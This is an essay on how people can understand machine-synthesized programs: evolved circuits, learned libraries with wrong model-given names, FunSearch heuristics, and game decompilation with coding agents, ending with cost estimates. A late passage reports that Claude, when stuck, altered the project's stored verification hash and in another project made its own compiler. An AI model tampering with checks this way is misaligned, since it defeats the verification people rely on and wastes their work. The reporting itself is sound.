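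This answers the objection only in part. If the tasks are bare lists of numbers, the role of f17 is to shorten the solutions to three unexplained tasks. A search can also keep useless code as long as it does no harm. And the score may reward something other than what people wanted. For example, in one of the NetHack translations that Bau reviewed, the line that deletes a healthy zombie has a clear role, which is to make the screen match the original.

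### A circuit that worked for unknown reasons

Some of the best evidence about interpreting things no one designed comes from hardware. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip whose cells can each compute a simple logical function of signals from their neighbors. A string of 1,800 bits sets what 100 of these cells do and how they connect. The circuit had to tell a 1,000-hertz tone from a 10,000-hertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. It had no clock, and a signal passes through a cell about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

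The search began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of sound, and measured the output voltage over each burst. The score was

(1/10) × | *k*₁ × (total for the five low tones) − *k*₂ × (total for the five high tones) |

where the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are almost equal, and ensure that a circuit which only copies its input to its output scores zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and higher-scoring strings had more offspring, with random changes and exchanges of bits. By generation 220 the best circuit was still mostly copying its input. By generation 2,800 it was nearly right. Along the way it had swapped which tone gave the high output, and the score allowed this because it ignores the sign of the difference. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, with a circuit that appeared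 perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered, ruling out about half by tracing the connections. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and undid any change that reduced performance. Only 32 cells remained, and some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of these still severely impaired the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The experiment showed that the circuit depended on these cells, but not how they worked.

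Researchers who later probed the circuit explained much of the rest. While the input is high, every feedback loop settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output reflects how long the pulse lasted. The researchers found no activity during the pulse that could be measuring its length. A simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy made from separate chips. The researchers suspected that electric charge builds up or drains away slowly somewhere in the chip, but could not confirm it. They did work out how the circuit amplifies the faint effect left by the pulse into a steady output. They also found that the unconnected cells lie beside signal paths whose exact delay is critical.

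They used the search history to compare the first ancestor that responded to the tones at all with its parent. The two had identical logic diagrams, which was further evidence that the timing did not come from signals circulating in the loops. Even without a full explanation of the circuit, they could answer the most practical question, which was whether it might start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation. This is very unlikely, because the circuit resets itself each time the input goes high.

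Synthesized software is usually easier to understand than the chip. The chip's wiring diagram left out physical effects that the circuit depended on, whereas the definition of f17 contains everything that determines its result.

### Learned libraries and the names LILO gave them

At the other extreme, readers could immediately explain many of the functions DreamCoder learned. After training on 80 line drawings, DreamCoder had a library of routines that included ones for polygons, circles and spirals, and a more abstract one that repeats any drawing around a center. After training on towers of toy blocks, it had routines for arches, staircases and bridges. In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it basic arithmetic and list operations, along with numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. After eight rounds it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. In the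 process it built vector sums and inner products, and then a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

These examples don't show how many of the libraries' functions a reader can explain. They also come from tasks that people selected. The physical laws came from exam study sheets, so it isn't surprising that physicists have names for the shared parts. Some of the intent in these libraries belongs to whoever chose the tasks. That intent becomes more general in the inverse-square function, whose purpose is to express what gravity and electricity have in common rather than either one alone.

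LILO also produces names, using a procedure called AutoDoc. For each learned function, a language model receives the function's code, the names and descriptions of the functions it has already documented, and up to ten solved tasks that use the new function. Each task has a short English description, such as "if there is vowel add i after that". The model can decline to name a function if it can't produce a good name, but it never declined in the experiments by Grand and colleagues.

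They report several errors, most of them in the graphics library. The model's description of a function called fn_34 says that each step doubles the distance the pen moves, when in fact every side of the polygon has the same length, two units. The model sometimes repeated an idea that suited one function in its description of another. Comparing the printed code with the names reveals further errors, in the last three rows of this table:

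| Function | Name from the model | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| fn_34 | double_length_loop_move_rotate | Draws a polygon with sides two units long |
| fn_44 | replace_first_occurrence | Replaces a word's first letter, whatever it is, with two given pieces of text |
| fn_49 | replace_substring_if_match | Adds text after every matching letter and replaces nothing |
| fn_60 | filter_objects_by_material | Selects metal objects only |

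Given "banana", "n" and "x", fn_44 returns "xnanana", although its name implies that it would change the first "n" to an "x" and return "baxana". Six of the ten descriptions in the string-editing library mention text "separated by periods", but the period in this code is a pattern that matches any letter, so the functions split a word into its letters. The model had access to its earlier descriptions as it worked, so it may have repeated a single misreading.

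The tasks contain enough information to correct these names. Every task that uses fn_49 is a request to add something after a letter, and one that uses fn_60 is a request for "the small metal cylinder". Binary analysts seldom have such direct evidence. The model had it and still produced misleading names, which suggests that the evidence is of limited use unless someone checks each name against it.

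### Programs that language models wrote and a search selected

In newer systems, a language model writes the candidate programs. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows a model some high-scoring programs and asks for similar ones, then scores the results and repeats. AlphaEvolve is a later system of the same kind. Both usually produce Python programs with ordinary variable names. FunSearch's developers said its programs tend to be interpretable.

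Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, tested that claim on two of FunSearch's best-known programs. The bin packing problem here is to pack items that arrive one by one into as few bins as possible. The standard "best fit" rule puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. Each FunSearch program gives every bin a priority, and the item goes into the bin with the highest priority.

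The program they call c12 handles items of 20 to 100 units and bins that hold 150. It is a list of 11 conditions on the space that would be left over. For an item of 60 units and three partly filled bins, it gives these priorities:

| Free space in the bin | Space left after packing | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 2 |
| 75 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.99 |

The item goes into the first bin. Without that bin, best fit would choose the one with 75 units free, but c12 chooses the one with 90. Herrmann and Pallez could explain why this works. No item is smaller than 20 units, so a gap of 15 can never be filled, while a gap of 30 may still hold another item. The program closes a bin only when the fit is tight, and otherwise leaves room for another item. Herrmann and Pallez also found that the conditions for gaps between 7 and 21 never affect the result, because an empty bin is always available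 and always has a higher priority. About half the program could therefore be removed.

They could not explain the second program, c14, by reading it. For an item of size *s*, a bin with *b* units free and a capacity of *c*, it starts with the score

(*b* − *c*)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³

and reverses its sign unless the item fits exactly. It then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez say that interpretation from the code alone ended at this line. Instead they compared c14's choices, item by item, with those of a rule that always uses the emptiest open bin. They found that c14 opens a new bin when the old one would have less than about 20 units left. That threshold appears nowhere in the code. Even then, their summary of c14 differs noticeably from what the program does, and they concluded that a complete black box would have needed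 the same experiments.

They then wrote their own rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a useful gap. With well-chosen thresholds, it used on average 0.71% fewer bins than program c12 and 0.12% fewer than program c14. All their experiments ran on a laptop in minutes. They admit that knowing a better solution existed may have helped them find it.

The idea of a useful gap explains why FunSearch's programs score well, although as far as anyone can tell, nobody had that idea while FunSearch was running. The explanation concerns the packing problem rather than a designer's thinking, and the researchers could check it. If the explanation is right, leaving gaps should help only when enough items arrive to fill them, and best fit did beat c12 with fewer than 90 items. An explanation of this kind can take the place of a designer's rationale in synthesized code, and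 it is easier to test than a guess about why Duqu's programmers chose C.

*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large hypercubes, which generalize squares and cubes to any dimension, in a graph. The graph's points are the *n*! possible orders of *n* objects, and a line joins two orders when a single swap turns one into the other. The search scored programs on the average size of the hypercubes they found for values of *n* from 10 to 50. Overnight, AlphaEvolve produced a program that did much better than anything the mathematicians had, apparently for every *n*, but they did not understand why it worked.

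Williamson says that they then had to "decompile" the Python into something with human meaning, which took several days. They recovered a natural construction that no person had put into the program. Its dimension grows like *n* log *n*. A hypercube of dimension *d* has 2^*d* corners, so *d* can't be more than log₂(*n*!), which also grows like *n* log *n*. The construction is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible.

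Names are less of a problem in such code than in a learned library, because a language model supplies them as it writes, but a name or comment may be wrong. A third packing program that Herrmann and Pallez examined, from a system called EoH, has a comment on nearly every line. One describes a "hybrid adjustment term to penalize large bins". But the line adds 0.8 to the score of a bin that would have a lot of space left and 0.3 to the others, and the program chooses the bin with the highest score, so the line favors the bins it is supposed to penalize. Language models tend to follow misleading names, so another model asked to explain the program might well repeat the mistake.

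### Proofs that computers check

A proof written for a computer to check is also a kind of program, and its specification is the theorem. Some computer-generated proofs are too long for anyone to read. Williamson cites a ten-year-old proof about Pythagorean triples that takes up 200 terabytes and has trillions of lines. Reading just one trillion lines, at one line per second, would take more than 30,000 years.

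For centuries a proof nearly always came with understanding, so mathematicians could treat one as a sign of the other. This began to change with the four-color theorem in the 1970s, when a computer checked thousands of cases. The mathematician William Thurston thought that proof was controversial because mathematicians wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought doubts about its correctness had little to do with the controversy. Williamson concludes that increasingly powerful systems will continue to produce proofs without understanding.

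Lean's check covers all cases, not just a sample, so it settles questions about correctness that remain open for every other program in this section. Each intermediate result also has an exact statement, and software can list the later results that depend on it, so a reader can find out what any part establishes and how it is used in the proof. This is still not the understanding that Naur had in mind. Mathematicians also want to know why the approach works and where else it might work, which Lean does not check.

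### What each reader has to work with

The cases above suggest that readers of synthesized programs and binary analysts have very different evidence:

| | Reader of a synthesized program | Binary analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The examples, score or theorem that the search had to satisfy | Usually none |
| Training tasks | Every task whose solution uses a given function, sometimes with a description | At most, the other functions that call it |
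| Search history | Earlier and rejected programs, if the system saved them | Occasionally an older version, as with Stuxnet |
| Other solutions | A new search under different constraints | Only the program as built |
| Human conventions | Those of the primitives, the tasks and any language model that wrote the code | The habits of programmers and compilers throughout |
| Reused libraries | The starting primitives | Standard code that tools can often recognize |
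| Ground truth | None for purpose or rationale | The original source code, at least in experiments |

Many systems save part of their search history because the search depends on it. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch keeps a database of programs in separate groups, and the open-source system OpenEvolve keeps an archive and shows the language model earlier programs to build on. A reader could use these records as the researchers used the ancestors of Thompson's circuit, and look for the change that first raised the score.

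Searching again has no real counterpart in binary analysis. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) shows one way to do this. It used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models behave in a strategic game. To explain the behavior, it examined the simplest program that fit the data well instead of the one that fit best, and treated that program as a hypothesis rather than as the true mechanism. A reader stuck on f17 could similarly rerun the search with f17 excluded, or with a heavier penalty on length, and see whether the new solutions are clearer.

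A second search resembles Naur's advice to discard a dead program and solve the problem again, but it produces another program that nobody understands yet. Naur expected the new team to learn by solving the problem itself. Herrmann and Pallez came closer to his advice when they wrote their own packing rule.

The advantages that only the binary analyst has are harder to replace. Human conventions let an expert skip routine code and be suspicious of an unusual loop. Name predictors already do badly when their input changes only slightly. An analyst can also start from known algorithms in reused libraries, but a learned library consists mostly of custom functions.

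Researchers could build a partial substitute for ground truth from the string-editing tasks that Grand and colleagues used. A program generated the rules behind these tasks, and each task has an English description. An experimenter could hide the descriptions, ask readers what each learned function is for, and compare their answers with the tasks that use it. This would measure how well readers recover the purposes people had when they set the tasks. It could not supply a correct answer about rationale. The best available test of rationale is the kind that Herrmann and Pallez used, in which researchers predict when the code should stop working well and check whether it does.

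## What it would cost to understand a large synthesized program

Nobody has published how much work it takes to understand a synthesized program with thousands of functions. The controlled experiments on reading whole programs used programs of fewer than 500 lines of source code. However, volunteers who rebuild old console games have worked through much larger binaries from beginning to end, and their projects give some idea of the effort required.

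### Rewriting whole games

In matching decompilation, people write source code for a program until it compiles to the same machine code as the original. According to VGC's *Zelda 64 has been fully decompiled, potentially opening the door for mods*, fans finished Super Mario 64 in 2019 after two years, and another group took nearly two years to finish The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time. That group spent more than three years on another Zelda game, Majora's Mask, Android Authority reported in *Goodbye, emulators* (2024). These are calendar times for teams of volunteers, so they can't be converted into hours of work.

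In *Decomperson*, Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) studied the same activity on small programs. In November 2020 they ran a 24-hour contest with 23 binaries compiled from a total of 1,486 lines of C, C++, Go, Rust and Swift. Players typed source code into a website, which compiled it and showed which instructions differed from the target, usually within two seconds. The binaries still had their function names, which made the task easier than it would be with stripped binaries.

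Of the 188 people who submitted code, 91 exactly matched at least one program, and together they matched all but one of the 23 programs. The players made 35,530 submissions and produced 329 exact solutions (counting one per team for each program), or about 108 submissions per solution. They worked in small steps, changing five lines in the average edit. Of the submissions that compiled, excluding Swift, 82% changed only one function.

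### What changed when agents joined

A project to decompile Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 racing game, began in September 2024, before coding agents were much help. Lewis, who leads the project, at first chose each function, tried to decompile it by hand and asked an agent only when stuck (Lewis, *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*).

In late 2025 Lewis wrote a script that gave Claude one function after another and could run unattended for more than eight hours. Lewis's *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* reports more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months. The share of matched code rose from about 25% to 58%. It then reached about 75%, according to Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, but progress stalled in January 2026 with 157 functions left. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions longer than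 1,000 instructions and did badly on graphics and matrix calculations.

The whole game matched by the end of May. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis thought a newer model, Codex 5.5, was the most effective on the last ten functions, but gave more credit to the people who answered questions and decompiled functions themselves. The project took about as long as the decompilation of Super Mario 64. The games and teams differ too much to compare their speed fairly, but Lewis's before-and-after figures suggest that agents made a large difference.

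In a small but more controlled benchmark, GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some conventional tools together on 60 functions from two unfinished game decompilation projects, with up to 12 attempts at each function. Over three runs per game, they matched 74% of the functions on average, but 12 functions never matched. A function still unmatched after three attempts had only about a one-in-four chance of matching later.

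Those functions came with helpful context, including a known compiler and up to five similar functions that people had already matched. In *Echo*, Bi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder set of 62 functions from the Mirai malware, whose compiler settings were unknown. GPT-5.6 matched 8.1% of them in one try and 12.9% in up to 20 tries. Their system, Echo, compiles each attempt and uses the instructions that differ from the original to guide the next one. It matched 35.5%. Some near misses differed from the original only in which registers they used, so these percentages understate how much behavior the systems recovered.

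### What an exact match proves

If a recompiled function is identical to the original, it does the same thing on every input, including those nobody would think to test. That is much stronger evidence than a passing test suite. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, nearly 5% of the rewrites that passed their tests behaved differently on other inputs. Burk and colleagues add that source code is more precise than a description. For example, the code determines what happens when the function is given an empty list, which the sentence "this function averages a list of integers" leaves open.

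A match doesn't show what a function is for, however. One matched function in Snowboard Kids 2, func_800B0858_1DD908, reads a number, raises it to 4 if it is lower, and passes it to another unnamed function. The number could be a speed, a volume or a count of players, and Lewis points out that the code doesn't show why the minimum is four. To find out, a reader has to look at where the number comes from and what the other function does with it.

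A match doesn't guarantee readable code either. Some projects use a permuter, a program that tries a huge number of small changes to the source to find ones that bring the compiled code closer to the original. Its results have the usual faults of an automated search guided by a score. Lewis's permuter reused variables illogically and added loops that run only once. Sometimes it improved the score by deleting a function call that the original contains. Claude treated these oddities as clues and built on them, and Lewis eventually removed the permuter.

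People can also understand a function they can't match. Lewis knew that an 86-instruction function calculated an inverse square root, but neither Lewis nor Claude could match it for months. In the contest, the top two teams passed every test on the one unsolved program, a Go program that draws a fractal. One of those teams had not realized that the original used complex numbers.

When every function in Snowboard Kids 2 matched, many still had generated names, and many data structures needed cleaning up. The Majora's Mask team also still had "tons of work to be done", according to GamesRadar's *After 3 years, these Legend of Zelda fans have finally finished decompiling*.

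A finished match is therefore close to a learned library's starting state. The code is complete and its behavior is not in doubt, but many functions have no meaningful names. Naming and documenting the code after the match is the part of a game project most like reading a synthesized program, and these projects have not reported how long it takes.

### An estimate for 10,000 functions

The closest measurement is the experiment by Basque and colleagues, in which experts spent about 67 minutes on a program of 26 functions and scored 4.8 out of 8 on average. What follows is a rough calculation from those figures, not a published result. If the time grows in proportion to the number of functions, 10,000 functions would take

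(10,000 / 26) × 67 minutes ≈ 25,800 minutes ≈ 430 hours

or nearly 11 working weeks for one expert. With about 17 lines of source code per function, as in the experiment, the program would have some 170,000 lines. That is somewhat more than the NetHack translation in which Bau found the vanishing zombie.

The 430 hours would produce only partial understanding. The experts could get a perfect score without explaining every function, and Basque and colleagues gave no points for identifying the sorting routine because nobody needed it for the solution.

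Other assumptions change the total a great deal:

| Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|
| Each function takes as long as in the experiment | 430 |
| 9,000 functions are variants of the other 1,000, and a variant takes a fifth of the time | 120 |
| The reader earns full marks, and every point takes equally long | 720 |
| For each function, the reader looks up five others for 30 seconds each | 850 |

The second row is optimistic but has some basis. Lewis made faster progress after telling Claude to start with functions that resembled ones already matched, because the finished code showed how to translate similar instructions. Lewis also found that tidying old matches made them better examples. A learned library should allow even more reuse, because a reader who has understood f17 once can apply that knowledge wherever f17 appears.

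The order of reading may matter too. One expert in the experiment named the innermost functions first and worked outward. Across all participants, the average visit to a function lasted 26 seconds when people asked the model about functions in this order and 47 seconds when they went through them one after another, though Basque and colleagues classify the effect as small. In a learned library, the same approach would start with functions built only from primitives, then move to the ones that call them.

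The last two rows of the table are probably more realistic for a reader who has to explain the whole program. Assuming that every point takes equally long is optimistic, because people tend to find the easy facts first. Experts also returned to each function more than nine times on average, even in programs of 26 functions, and they returned more often to longer functions (a correlation of about 0.76). In a program of 10,000 functions, a reader will have forgotten most of them by the time another function calls them. Looking up five functions for every new one would roughly double the time.

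Synthesized functions can also be much denser than the C functions in the experiment. If a symbol refers to another learned function, the reader may have to follow a chain of definitions to understand the original function.

### How naming errors add up

An explanation of one function usually depends on what several others do. Suppose an explanation depends on *n* functions, and each has the same probability *p* of having a correct name. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the names are correct is *p*ⁿ. The first three rows use the accuracies that Basque and colleagues measured for known algorithms and other functions:

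| Chance that each name is correct | All 5 correct | All 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (models, other functions) | 6% | 0.4% |
| 65% (people, other functions) | 12% | 1% |
| 85% (models, known algorithms) | 44% | 20% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |

At 85% accuracy, an explanation that relies on five such names is more likely than not to contain a mistake. For a 90% chance that all five are right, each name would have to be right about 98% of the time. Newer models are probably more accurate, but their errors compound in the same way.

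The calculation treats any wrong name as fatal, although some would do little harm. It also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when one model names a whole library. In LILO's string-editing library, for example, the model made the same mistake about periods in six of ten descriptions. If the errors always occurred together, all five names would be correct 57% of the time, rather than 6%, and all five would be wrong the other 43%. The mistakes would be harder to notice, however, because five names based on the same misreading can be consistent with each other, while one wrong name among four correct ones may look out of place.

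Shared context can also make each name more accurate. For example, one model stopped mislabeling decryption as encryption when it was given related functions together. The benefit of checking names is easier to predict. If a reviewer corrects eight out of every ten wrong names, accuracy rises from 57% to about 91%, and the chance that five names are all correct rises from 6% to 64%.

### The price of an explanation

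Running an agent on a binary is cheap. On Quesma's benchmark, early 2026 models used Ghidra's decompiler through Python at an average cost of 2 to 38 cents per run, in 2 to 24 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every time for 14 cents in about 3 minutes, and GLM-4.7 passed every time for 8 cents in about 12 minutes. A second Quesma task, which also involved processing the decompiler's output, typically cost 11 to 90 cents. These tasks mainly involve operating a decompiler, so explaining a program is likely to cost more.

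A more cautious figure is $5 per 26 functions, the larger of the two budgets that Benkraouda and colleagues gave agents for a single puzzle. At that price, explaining 10,000 functions would cost about $1,900. The three best models in the study by Doria and colleagues needed about 11 minutes for a program of 26 functions. At that rate, 10,000 functions would take about 70 hours, though running many agents at once might make this much shorter.

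Difficult functions can cost far more than average ones. GambiConf's *Fable 5* compared Fable 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55 functions and found that Fable 5 did better on the hard ones but cost four times as much. In Lewis's project, 85% of the functions that Claude matched needed no more than 28 attempts, but one took 87. A single unattended task could use up the allowance of an expensive subscription within days, so Lewis gave routine cleanup to a cheaper model.

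### The price of checking it

Producing an explanation is only part of the cost, because someone also has to check whether it is true. If a person spent one minute checking each function's explanation, 10,000 functions would take 167 hours. At $100 an hour, that is almost $17,000, nearly nine times the estimated cost of producing the explanations.

Checking a random sample would take much less time, a little over three hours for 200 names at the same speed. If 20 of them were wrong, the error rate for the whole library would probably be between 6% and 15%. The reader would then know roughly how many of the 10,000 names were wrong, but not which ones.

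Matching decompilation shows how useful an easy check can be. Compiling a function and comparing the bytes takes a computer very little work, which is why Claude could make 87 attempts. Claims about the behavior of f17 are nearly as easy to check.

Even an automatic check needs protection from the agent. When Claude could not match one function, it changed the stored hash that the project used to verify the game. Lewis had to discard all the work done after that, and then blocked edits to the hash. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes a similar problem in a project to decompile the Game Boy Advance game Klonoa. Claude got stuck and made its own version of the compiler. The project's founder initially accepted Claude's reasons, but more experienced decompilers quickly rejected them.

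The Klonoa project has 663 functions and had matched 51% of the game's code when its founder described it. The founder now considers the project's main risk to be "cognitive debt", which builds up when agents add code faster than people understand it. The same kind of debt would build up if an agent explained 10,000 functions and nobody checked the explanations.

A program's purpose is harder to check than its behavior, especially when an explanation predicts nothing that people can observe. Klonoa's founder let Claude play the game in an emulator, partly to find better names for its data. Claude noticed a number that fell whenever the character was hit, and concluded that the number counted stones the character drops. It had confused the game with Sonic the Hedgehog, whose hero loses rings when hit. The observation was useful, but only someone who knew Klonoa could reject the explanation.

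Claude also reported that the screen for deleting saved data contains a hidden minigame, which nobody seems to have found in 25 years. The founder suspected Claude had made this up, but the minigame was real. Anyone can check the claim by pressing the right buttons.

Many functions in a learned library have no such visible effect, so a reader has to compare each proposed purpose with the tasks that use the function. If every function appeared in three tasks, 10,000 functions would require up to 30,000 comparisons. A reader with limited time could start with the functions that the most other functions depend on. Checking the top 500 for one minute each would take about eight hours.
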